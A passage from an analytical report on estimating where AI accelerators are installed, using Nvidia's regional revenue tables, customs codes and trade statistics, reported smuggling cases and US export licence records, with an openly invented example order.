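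Finding the companies that use the chips is harder. In filings from 2024 and 2025, Nvidia used purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources to estimate its revenue from some large indirect customers, and warned that actual revenue might differ. So Nvidia had at least some records that connected sales to final buyers. In its regional and customer notes for the first two quarters of fiscal 2027, Nvidia describes indirect customers but gives no revenue estimates for them. A government with the power to demand company records could ask for those estimates and the purchase orders behind them.

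Restatements can also accidentally reveal how much a customer bought. In 2026 Nvidia began to divide its data-centre revenue between "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies and makes up about half, and a group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. In the quarter to July it moved one company into Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and recalculated the earlier figures. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to April from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion, a difference of $5.2 billion. Readers can calculate the restated figure by subtracting the July quarter from the new half-year total.

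If Nvidia made no other change, that unnamed company accounted for $5.2 billion of data-centre revenue in three months. The same subtraction gives $4.7 billion for the quarter to April 2025. The company made up 6 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, too little for Nvidia to have to list it as a large customer.

Occasionally a filing identifies a specific site. In the July filing, Nvidia disclosed that it would guarantee lease and power payments for an affiliate of OpenAI at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with a planned capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in fiscal 2029, so the note doesn't cover chips already sold, but it gives an inspector the place, the landlord and the tenant years before the chips arrive. Nvidia had to describe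 the guarantees because they put up to $105 billion at risk. It has no similar reason to disclose the address of an ordinary sale.

### How other companies assign their sales

Nvidia's suppliers, competitors and customers publish regional tables too, but their methods differ.

| Company | Role | How it assigns revenue to a place |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | makes the chips | mainly by the customer's headquarters |
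| AMD | designs accelerators | by the customer's billing location |
| Broadcom | develops and supplies custom chips, including Google's TPUs | mainly by the shipment or delivery location that the buyer specifies |
| Supermicro | builds servers | by the place to which it ships the product |
| Dell | builds servers | by the customer's location, split only into the US and all foreign countries |

The legal place of a sale can be far from any user. Broadcom states that ownership of most of its products passes to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia. If it assigned revenue on that basis, Malaysia would appear to be one of the world's largest markets for custom AI chips. Under the method it uses, chips sent to a server plant in Asia count as Asian revenue, whichever country the finished servers go to.

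Combining these tables can count the same chips under several countries, as the invented Halden Cloud order from the first section shows. The Taiwanese server maker assembled Halden's servers in Mexico, sent the invoice to Ireland and delivered the servers to the Netherlands. TSMC would record its part of the order under the United States, because its customer is the American chip designer. The designer would record its sale under Taiwan if it used Nvidia's or AMD's method, and under Mexico if it used Broadcom's. The server maker would record its own, larger sale under the Netherlands if it used Supermicro's method, and probably under Ireland if it used Dell's. No company would record a sale under Sweden, where the chips ended up.

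Of the five methods, Supermicro's comes closest to the installation location, because servers are usually the last product to cross a border on the way to a data centre. It still fails when the buyer uses a warehouse or sends the servers on.

The three companies' revenue figures also overlap. The price of a server includes the price of its accelerators, which includes what TSMC charged to make them, so adding the figures would count much of the same money three times.

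Companies listed in Taiwan must report each month's revenue by the tenth of the next month, so figures for the server makers Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, like TSMC's, appear long before Nvidia's quarterly accounts. These figures help show when servers were delivered. If Taiwanese companies bought $27.0 billion of Nvidia's products between late April and late July 2026, their own sales should have risen in those months or soon afterwards, as they delivered the servers. If sales did not rise, the companies were probably holding unfinished machines or waiting for parts, and a count of installed chips should not yet include the chips they bought.

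The monthly figures are much less useful for counting accelerators. They cover all of a company's products, which for Foxconn include iPhones. The revenue reported for identical racks also depends on who buys the accelerators. A server maker that buys them and resells them in finished servers reports their full price as revenue, while one that assembles servers using a customer's own accelerators reports little more than a fee.

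### Using the tables in a baseline

Regional tables are most reliable for setting limits on what particular companies could have bought. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker declares, under an agreement, that it bought $12 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July 2026. Only one direct customer bought that much, and the arithmetic above puts that customer in the United States. The server maker would have to explain the discrepancy, perhaps by showing that it had counted goods Nvidia recorded in another quarter. Foreign inspectors could run this check too, since it needs no confidential information.

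Trends are also informative if the method stays the same. On the headquarters basis, the American share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 52 per cent in the year to January 2024 to 59 and then 69 per cent in the next two years. China's share fell from 20 to 19 and then 9 per cent. Other evidence is consistent with the drop to 9 per cent. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to April 2025 and none in the same quarter of 2026, after the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. The trend is in dollars, though, and a dollar spent on H20s in 2024 bought a different amount of computing power from one spent on B300s in 2026.

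An investigator can also use a sudden change in a row to decide which records to request. For example, after Taiwan's jump in the summer of 2026, the US government could ask Nvidia for a list of its Taiwanese direct customers, the amount each bought and the delivery addresses. US or Taiwanese authorities could then ask each server maker where it sent the finished machines. Nvidia must already have most of the records requested from it, because its accountants needed every customer's headquarters location to build the table.

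Readers cannot use the tables to check a country's declaration of its own chips. Suppose a European government declares 200,000 B300s, all bought in the year to January 2026. At $43,000 each, they would have cost $8.6 billion, twice the revenue Nvidia recorded that year for all countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China combined. The declaration could still be accurate if the owners bought their servers from Dell or Quanta. It could also be far too low, and Nvidia's regional revenue would be the same.

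## Using customs records and trade statistics

Customs records track where goods physically go, so they avoid the main weakness of Nvidia's regional table. If a Taiwanese company sends servers to a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysian customs normally records their arrival, even if the owner has its headquarters in Singapore and paid through an office in Ireland. Almost every country keeps such records, including the ones that Nvidia groups under "Other". However, customs codes are designed for collecting duty, and the codes that cover AI accelerators also cover office servers, laptop circuit boards and gaming cards.

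### Entries and monthly statistics

An importer or its broker files a customs entry for each consignment. The entry lists the parties and the commodity code, value, quantity and country of origin of each type of good. Customs officers can also ask for the invoice, packing list and air waybill. For the 500 servers in the invented Halden Cloud order, the Dutch entry would give the date, the importer's name and a value of perhaps $180 million. The packing list might include serial numbers.

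Statistical offices add up these customs entries and publish the value, and often the quantity, of goods traded under each code with each partner country, usually within a month or two. They leave out the companies' names. A reader of the Dutch statistics would see that server imports from Mexico had jumped by $180 million but not that a single order was responsible. Anyone can look up the totals, and the United Nations collects them from most countries in a database called Comtrade. Foreign inspectors could therefore use the statistics from the first day of an agreement, but they would need the customs service's help to see individual entries.

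### The codes that accelerators share

Almost all countries classify goods with the same six-digit Harmonized System (HS) codes and add further digits of their own. Accelerators are shipped mainly under four of the six-digit codes, depending on how fully assembled they are.

| HS code | Official category | Accelerators that travel under it | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | processors and controllers | packaged chips not yet on a board | processors for phones, PCs and cars |
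| 8473.30 | parts and accessories of computers | modules and baseboards | motherboards, memory modules, computer cases |
| 8471.50 | processing units | complete servers and racks | ordinary servers, desktop PCs sold without screens |
| 8471.80 | other units of computers | accelerator cards | gaming graphics cards, other add-in cards |

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, a filing guide for the chip tariff of January 2026, lists codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 for advanced accelerators. It omits 8542.31, probably because the chips in the modules Nvidia sells are already mounted on a circuit board. An investigator still needs 8542.31 to trace packaged chips sent to another country for mounting.

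Choosing between the codes takes some judgement. An exporter may declare an accelerator board as a part (8473.30) while the importer declares it as a unit (8471.80), so the same consignment appears under different codes in the two countries' statistics. Anyone looking for accelerators should collect and compare data for all four codes, because a sudden fall in one and rise in another may only mean that a large importer changed its broker.

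Quantities are even less reliable than codes. The Wire China, a news magazine, describes a court case in which Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Each baseboard holds up to eight chips, so a customs quantity of 60 could mean 480 accelerators at $22,500 each.

The average value per item can help separate AI servers from other computers. Halden's servers would average $360,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. If the Netherlands had imported nothing else from Mexico under that code, the average would reveal the order. But if 50,000 desktop PCs worth $800 each had arrived in the same month, the average would drop to about $4,400, which looks like ordinary office equipment. The method therefore works best for countries that import few other computers under the same code, or for single entries.

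### Turning a trade total into chips

The United States imported $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The description matches code 8471.50, which covers complete servers. To estimate how many accelerators these imports contained, an investigator has to decide how much of the total was AI servers and choose a price per accelerator that includes the rest of the server.

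The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* reports that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, paid about $100 million for 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks. At 72 chips a rack, that is 2,304 chips at about $43,400 each, which an investigator could use as a low price. For a high price, the investigator could take $49,000, the top of Epoch AI's range for the newer B300, and add 38 per cent, because an eight-chip H100 server reportedly sells for that much more than its chips. This gives about $68,000 a chip.

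| Share of the $143.2 billion that was AI servers | Chips at $68,000 each | Chips at $43,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 2.1 million | 3.3 million |
| three quarters | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |
| half | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of three, and the assumed share of AI servers affects them about as much as the assumed price. An investigator could narrow the range for that share by looking up the value of trade under the same code in 2022, before the boom in AI servers, and treating that amount, with some allowance for growth, as the ordinary trade in computers.

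The 3.3 million figure in the top right corner is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $38,000 each, the bottom of the B300's price range, that many chips would have brought Nvidia $125 billion. Its total revenue from February to July 2026 was $177.8 billion, including revenue from networking, PCs, cars and every accelerator it sold for use outside the United States.

Custom chips raise the estimate because they are cheaper. Suppose that a tenth of the total, $14.3 billion, was servers built around chips such as Google's TPUs, at a hypothetical price of $20,000 per installed chip. Those servers would contain about 716,000 accelerators, more than twice as many as the same money would buy at $43,400. The trade total doesn't separate out spending on these chips, so the investigator also needs Epoch AI's estimates for each designer.

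Even a perfect conversion would count only accelerators that arrived in finished servers. It would miss boards that American factories build into servers, which enter under 8473.30. The import figure also includes servers later shipped to other countries, unless those exports are subtracted.

### Comparing the exporter's figure with the importer's

Each shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. Economists call the comparison mirror statistics. The two figures almost never agree exactly, mostly for innocent reasons. Many countries exclude freight and insurance when valuing exports but include both when valuing imports. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Importing countries usually attribute goods to the country where they were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of.

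Suppose, using invented figures, that Taiwan reports exporting $30 billion of servers to Malaysia in a year, while Malaysia reports importing $24 billion from Taiwan. An investigator might subtract $0.2 billion for freight and insurance from Malaysia's figure, which widens the gap to $6.2 billion. Goods still in transit at year-end might account for $0.3 billion. The investigator might also find, under other codes, $3 billion of the same machines that Malaysian importers had declared as parts. That leaves $2.9 billion unexplained, or between 43,000 and 67,000 chips at the prices above. If only 60 per cent of the trade was AI servers, the range falls to between 26,000 and 40,000.

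The unexplained chips could have been in transit through Malaysia to another country, or an importer could have declared them as something else. Either possibility would justify asking both customs services for the individual entries behind their totals. A small gap between the totals would not rule out smuggling, because errors in the opposite direction could offset it.

Investigators can also compare customs data with a company's internal documents, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 included $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware.

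The difference of $8.7 billion would pay for 130,000 to 200,000 chips, but nobody has shown that those chips are missing. Some approved contracts may not have led to deliveries, and some hardware may have arrived after the import data ended. Suppliers or data-centre owners may also have imported machines in their own names. Reuters found no evidence in the documents that hardware had gone to China. An investigator with access to the contracts could match each order to a customs entry, leaving a manageable list of unmatched orders to ask the company about.

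### Headings defined by performance and use

In January 2026 the United States created tariff headings that depend on a chip's performance and the buyer's intended use. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) places a 25 per cent duty on certain chips and on goods that contain them, and exempts most uses within the United States.

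The limits rely on total processing performance, which American export rules also use. The proclamation defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it operates on. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and it is doubled because each one counts as two operations. An H200 reaches about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting multiplies and adds separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

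The duty applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. These narrow ranges are set around two products. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a law firm's summary, notes that the White House named them as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 computes as fast as the H200 but falls outside the ranges because its memory is slower. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall outside because their TPP is far too high.

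An importer using any of the three codes in the filing guide adds one of nine headings to the entry.

| Heading | What the importer declares | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | within the limits, with no exempt use | 25% |
| 9903.79.02 | in one of the three codes but outside the limits | none |
| 9903.79.03 | for a US data centre with over 100 megawatts of new AI load | none |
| 9903.79.04 to .06 | for repairs, for research and development, or for start-ups | none |
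| 9903.79.07 to .09 | for consumer products, civil industry or the public sector | none |

The US government taxes these two chips because of a change in its export policy. From January 2026 it was willing to license some chips for China case by case, provided they were first tested in the United States. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the tariff gives the government a share of those sales as the chips enter the country. In principle, heading 9903.79.01 should therefore identify chips passing through the United States to China. There may have been few of these at first, since Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences by April 2026.

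Heading 9903.79.03 is the most interesting for a baseline. Customs officers could use it to list everyone who imported H200s for a large American data centre, with dates and values. The list would be incomplete, because a 60-megawatt data centre doesn't meet the heading's definition and its owner would have to claim another exemption or pay the duty. Importers also choose the heading themselves, and the choice can save them $75,000 in duty on a $300,000 server. Customs therefore has a good reason to check these claims, which makes the entries more trustworthy than those that don't affect the duty owed.

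Most accelerators that entered the United States in 2026 are probably recorded under 9903.79.02, along with ordinary servers and computer parts. Hsiao attributes the tiny amount of duty on the $143.2 billion of imports to the exemption for data centres. That may be true for H200s, but Blackwell machines, which by then probably accounted for most of the AI servers, would not have owed the duty even without the exemption.

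The published statistics are unlikely to separate the nine groups, because under the filing guide importers report the value of the goods against the ordinary code, and the monthly totals follow those codes. Only the US government can readily sort its entries by the new headings.

A government that wanted a better record could easily extend this method by creating a duty-free tariff heading for accelerators at or above a single total processing performance (TPP) threshold, such as 4,800. Every customs entry for a powerful accelerator would then carry that heading, but only from the date it took effect.

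The existing headings may not last long, and new ones would break the series after a year or so. The Commerce Department was due to review chips for data centres by 1 July 2026, but Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that no review had appeared by 27 August. In late November the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, reported that Washington had still not announced its broader chip tariffs.

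### Where shipments drop out of the figures

Goods in transit can pass through a country without appearing in its import statistics. The 60 baseboards that Hao Global bought went by road from North Carolina to New York, by air to Singapore, and on to Hong Kong. If they only changed planes in Singapore, Singapore's import figures would not include them. The buyer had told Lenovo that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real customer was in Shenzhen. Lenovo's sales records would therefore have shown the wrong country, and only an accurate export filing could have corrected the error.

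Re-exports create the opposite problem, because the chips still count as imports after they have left the country. Subtracting exports from imports solves this if the exporter declares the goods truthfully. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, worth about $12.1 million, that the exporter had allegedly declared as electronic components. Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five attempts, including 72 servers seized in June, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If these 102 servers had got through, Malaysia's statistics would have counted them as component exports and overstated its net imports of servers by the same number.

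Outlook India describes a US indictment involving an earlier stage of the same route. Prosecutors allege that Earthmade Computer, a supplier, used false end-user documents to send 27 servers worth $7.6 million to Kuala Lumpur, and that the servers then went to a buyer in China. Even an accurate tally of US exports would have listed those servers under Malaysia.

Free zones are areas where no duty is charged on goods until they enter the local market. Some countries count goods as imports when they reach the zone, and others only when they leave it for the local market. Under the second system, a data centre inside a zone could hold thousands of accelerators that never appear as imports. An investigator should check which system a country uses before comparing its figures with another country's.

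Assembly in a third country also changes the code under which chips are recorded. Halden's 4,000 accelerators left Taiwan for Mexico as modules, probably under 8473.30, and left Mexico for the Netherlands as servers under 8471.50. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports one code at a time would make the country look like a large consumer of computer parts and a large producer of servers. The investigator has to convert both flows into chip counts before subtracting.

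The final move to Sweden leaves no customs entry, but Intrastat may provide a weaker record. Under this scheme, EU countries survey their larger traders about goods moving within the Union, so Swedish statistics might include the servers if Halden or its contractor reported them.

Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, like Halden's modules bound for Mexico, do not appear in US export filings, even though US export rules still apply to them. The United States would have to ask Taiwan or Malaysia for the customs entries. Customs records also do not cover chips that never cross a border as finished products. Huawei's accelerators are mostly for use in China, and no customs agency would record one that went from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre.

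### Who can read a single shipment

For goods that leave the United States, the export filing lists the export classification, the final recipient declared by the exporter, the destination country, the commodity code and the value. The public cannot see these filings because Title 13 of the US Code exempts them from disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Foreign inspectors working under an agreement would probably need such a decision or a new law to see them.

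Researchers outside government rely on companies that sell shipment data. These companies collect the records of individual shipments that countries release or carriers supply, so coverage varies greatly. In the United States, the main public source is ship cargo manifests, and importers can ask customs to withhold their names. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the disclosure law does not cover aircraft manifests, which limits this source because accelerators often travel by air.

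Trade records vary in detail as much as in coverage, and some are detailed enough to identify a chip generation. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* describes trade records in which Aivres, a California server maker with a Chinese parent, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, or between 44,000 and 69,000 accelerators at the earlier prices. The recipients included Megaspeed.

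Some trade records are too vague to show which chips were shipped. WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, investigated a Chinese reseller that had advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Russian buyers. According to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, the commercial database 52WMB showed the reseller sending servers and semiconductors to Russia over three years, but it did not name the processor's maker. WireScreen could not confirm that the shipments included any restricted Nvidia chips.

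Shippers' descriptions of their cargo can also mislead. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One from Malaysia in early 2025 was labeled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and has no H100, so someone had either made a mistake or tried to make the cargo look less sensitive. The listed exporter was a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, and the investigators could not identify the supplier behind it.

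Trade records show that Malaysian companies imported A100s from a firm in Mumbai in 2024, and that Indian companies bought A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch, with delivery from Taiwan. This is a plausible route from Nvidia to China through India and Malaysia. But without serial numbers, the records cannot show that the A100s entering Malaysia were the same ones that left.

### C4ADS's search for diverted chips

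C4ADS, which receives most of its funding from the US government, made a larger search of this kind. Its September 2026 report combines Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and company registers. The researchers searched trade data from 2022 to 2025 for records of exports from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China that explicitly mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. They identified 50 shipments, all from 2023 or later, worth about $13.4 million.

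The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists the products as A100s, H100s and chips of the AD102 series. AD102 is used in the RTX 4090 gaming card and in some professional and data-centre cards, so part of the $13.4 million may not have been for accelerators.

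Two Hong Kong importers, Profit New Limited and ELB International, dominate the data. Profit New's trade on a single day in March 2025 came to $8.7 million, probably because buyers were hurrying to beat the tighter US controls of April 2025. If all of that trade is included in the four-year total of $13.4 million, that day accounts for nearly two thirds of it. Some of the expensive shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance value, and others had suspiciously round prices. These are useful warning signs for an investigator who can see individual entries, although careless data entry could leave the same gaps.

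All Eyes on Wagner also reported on ELB, finding that a Vietnamese company had sent it 24 A100s in two shipments in 2024. This makes ELB's role more credible, but the two groups may well have used the same Vietnamese records, so their findings can't be counted as independent observations of the chips.

The $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS found would amount to 420 to 540 chips if all were H100s at their 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000. If all were A100s at $10,000 each, they would amount to 1,340 chips, which have less computing power than 540 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The shipments C4ADS found are less than 0.1% of that median. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips named in a document.

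The study is more useful for the names it supplies than for its total. Hong Kong's customs service, or Vietnam's, could search all its entries for Profit New and ELB, including entries with vague descriptions. C4ADS presents Megaspeed's $4.6 billion as the import total of a company with unclear owners. Some accounts of the report add that figure to the chips that reached China, but a record of hardware arriving in Southeast Asia does not show that the hardware left.

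C4ADS used government procurement contracts to trace the last stage of the journey, inside China. In contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. C4ADS and the New York Times had earlier searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found chips that Tom's Hardware values at $6.48 million.

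A procurement contract names the user and often the purpose, which a customs entry for the same chips rarely does. The chips can still be hard to spot, because buyers often include them in large orders with many products and suppliers. These contracts also cover mainly public bodies. Private Chinese companies probably use far more accelerators than universities do, but they have no comparable duty to publish their purchases.

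## Using export licence files

An export licence file starts when a company asks a government for permission to ship, before the goods reach a border and a customs entry is made. It also records who will use the chips and for what, which customs entries usually omit. BIS, the US export-control agency, almost certainly holds the largest set of these files for AI accelerators. However, most shipments did not need permission, so BIS has no licence files for them.

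### What an application contains

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends mainly on the item's classification (ECCN), its destination and the buyer. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and the boards, servers and racks that contain them come under 4A090. For data-centre chips, the main test in 3A090 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and an H100 has more than three times that. Weaker chips can also qualify if they get a lot of performance out of a small piece of silicon:

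performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Nvidia designed the H20, its chip for China, to stay just under the limits in 3A090, which would have covered it at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, and dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia could therefore sell H20s in China without a licence until April 2025. The company says the US government then told it that a licence was required because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth.

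Some accelerators and servers have a different export classification number because they also contain encryption functions. The suffix .z, as in 5A992.z, marks those that reach the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. An investigator who searched BIS's files only for 3A090 and 4A090 would miss them.

The application form has fields for the purchaser, any intermediate consignee that handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee that receives them, and the end users. It also has fields for each item's ECCN, model, quantity, unit price and total value. The applicant also describes the specific end use and often attaches a statement signed by the buyer.

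Halden Cloud's invented order needed no licence, because Sweden was never a restricted destination in practice. If Halden had sent the same 500 servers to Saudi Arabia, the server maker would have had to apply for one. The application would have named Halden's Irish office as purchaser, the Dutch contractor as intermediate consignee and the Saudi data centre's operator as ultimate consignee, and given a value of perhaps $180 million. One file would have held the billing, shipping and installation locations, which for the Swedish order are scattered across several companies' records. The application might still list the quantity as 500 servers, so an investigator would need the model number to work out that they contained 4,000 accelerators.

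A licence can also impose conditions. Nvidia mentions conditions on how buyers install, maintain and use its products, and some that limit foreign firms' ability to build large clusters and rent them out. When a condition requires the buyer to report back, those reports add records to the file after the shipment.

BIS also has the applications it refused. They name buyers who wanted accelerators but could not get them legally, so they would be a good place to start looking for smuggled chips.

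### From permission to delivery

A licence authorises a company to ship up to a stated quantity, but the company may ship less or nothing. Nvidia had licences to sell some H20s to Chinese customers from August 2025. Game Industry Library reports that Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from these sales by late October. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is about 3,800 to 5,000 chips.

When goods leave the United States, the exporter enters the licence number in the export filing, so officials can subtract each shipment from the authorised quantity. A server shipped from Mexico to Saudi Arabia needs a US licence but has no US export filing. BIS then has to rely on any reports the licence requires, or ask the company or the other countries' customs services.

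Neither document proves that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. BIS uses end-use checks for that, in which its officers or embassy staff visit a buyer before BIS approves a licence or after the goods arrive. These visits can catch errors that no document reveals. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed building near Beijing empty, and the property managers had no record of the company. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm that the US government had put on a restricted list in 2024.

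An empty office doesn't show that chips went missing, and New Matrix may have had another site, but someone could have checked the address in an afternoon. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, officials may have checked the statements in the H200 licence files less than usual, and an investigator should give those statements less weight.

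Checks are scarce partly because BIS lacks the resources to do more. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. The paper recommends visiting sites only for high-risk exports, because visits are labour-intensive and expensive. An auditor could direct a video tour by phone at much lower cost, but the data centre could stage it. Private auditors could do some of the work, though BIS has no system for accrediting them.

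Inspections are harder still in China, where BIS's officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site. A successful visit establishes only where the chips were that day. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes that a buyer can move chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits.

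### Which destinations needed a licence

The list of restricted destinations has changed many times since 2022. BIS made some changes by publishing rules and others by sending letters to companies. The dates of the letters below are from Nvidia's accounts. BIS released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and a year later the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to many more countries.

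The rules rely on lettered country groups. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

| Date | Measure | Where accelerators needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | letter to Nvidia | A100s and H100s to China and Russia |
| 7 October 2022 | first rule | items under the new ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 to China |
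| July 2023 | letter to Nvidia | some A100s and H100s to certain other customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East |
| 17 October 2023, published 25 October | second rule | groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few close partners, and companies anywhere with headquarters in D:5 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | the whole world, but BIS never enforced it |
| April 2025 | letter to Nvidia | H20s as well, to China and the rest of D:5 |
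| 13 May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | as before January 2025, plus the H20 |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | no change, but easier approval for some exports to China |
| 14 July 2026 | rule on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | no licence for approved users in the UAE |
| 19 November 2026 | rule on remote access | adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and some data centres in any country |

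The AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers, is easy to misread. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule stayed on the books until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Anyone who looked up the regulations in early 2026 would therefore have found a worldwide licence requirement that no exporter was following. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS kept enforcing the older requirements throughout.

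Export licence files are a poor source for total shipments because they cover the least where accelerators are most common. Sales within the United States need no export licence, and American companies accounted for 69 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Shipments to most of Europe, Japan and Taiwan did not need one either. Licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became compulsory only in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that all four had regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025 would appear in licence files only if BIS or the exporter had regarded Megaspeed as a Chinese company.

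Even for China, the files leave out most legal sales. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, slowed versions of the A100 and H100, without licences until October 2023. Before April 2025, it also sold nearly all of its roughly 1.5 million H20s without licences. The files for China probably contain far more applications than records of deliveries.

The rule of November 2026 will fill part of the gap, though mostly for future shipments. It requires a licence for any data centre, in any country, that gives companies based in China or elsewhere in D:5 remote access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s or 300 B200s). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Unlike ordinary licence files, applications due by 17 February 2027 will therefore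 describe accelerators that owners installed months or years earlier.

The rule might also lead companies to disclose past violations. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power of a data centre abroad, and has asked companies that broke this requirement to disclose it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and a company that disagrees with BIS has little reason to come forward. Companies that do will give BIS a record of chips they had not thought needed a licence.

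### Shipments that skip the application

Even where a licence requirement exists, an exporter can sometimes ship under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. The exporter enters the exception's code in any US export filing and keeps its own documents. BIS receives no application, and the information it gets instead varies widely.

| Route | Who could use it | What BIS receives |
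|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing | exporters of weaker controlled chips to D:5 countries | advance notice of each sale |
| Data Center Validated End-User, abolished November 2026 | approved foreign data centres | reports twice a year |
| UAE approved users, from July 2026 | sellers to listed government bodies and companies | no application |
| US-headquartered buyers in the five new countries, from November 2026 | sellers to American companies there | monthly reports |

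The Data Center Validated End-User programme was the most useful for a baseline, because it required the inventory log described in the first section. BIS abolished it along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, ending one of the few duties to tell the government what was on site. BIS also removed two January 2025 licence exceptions but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send chips without a licence to factories in some restricted countries for assembly. A module sent to a server plant in Vietnam could therefore leave no licence file, while the finished server might need a licence when it leaves.

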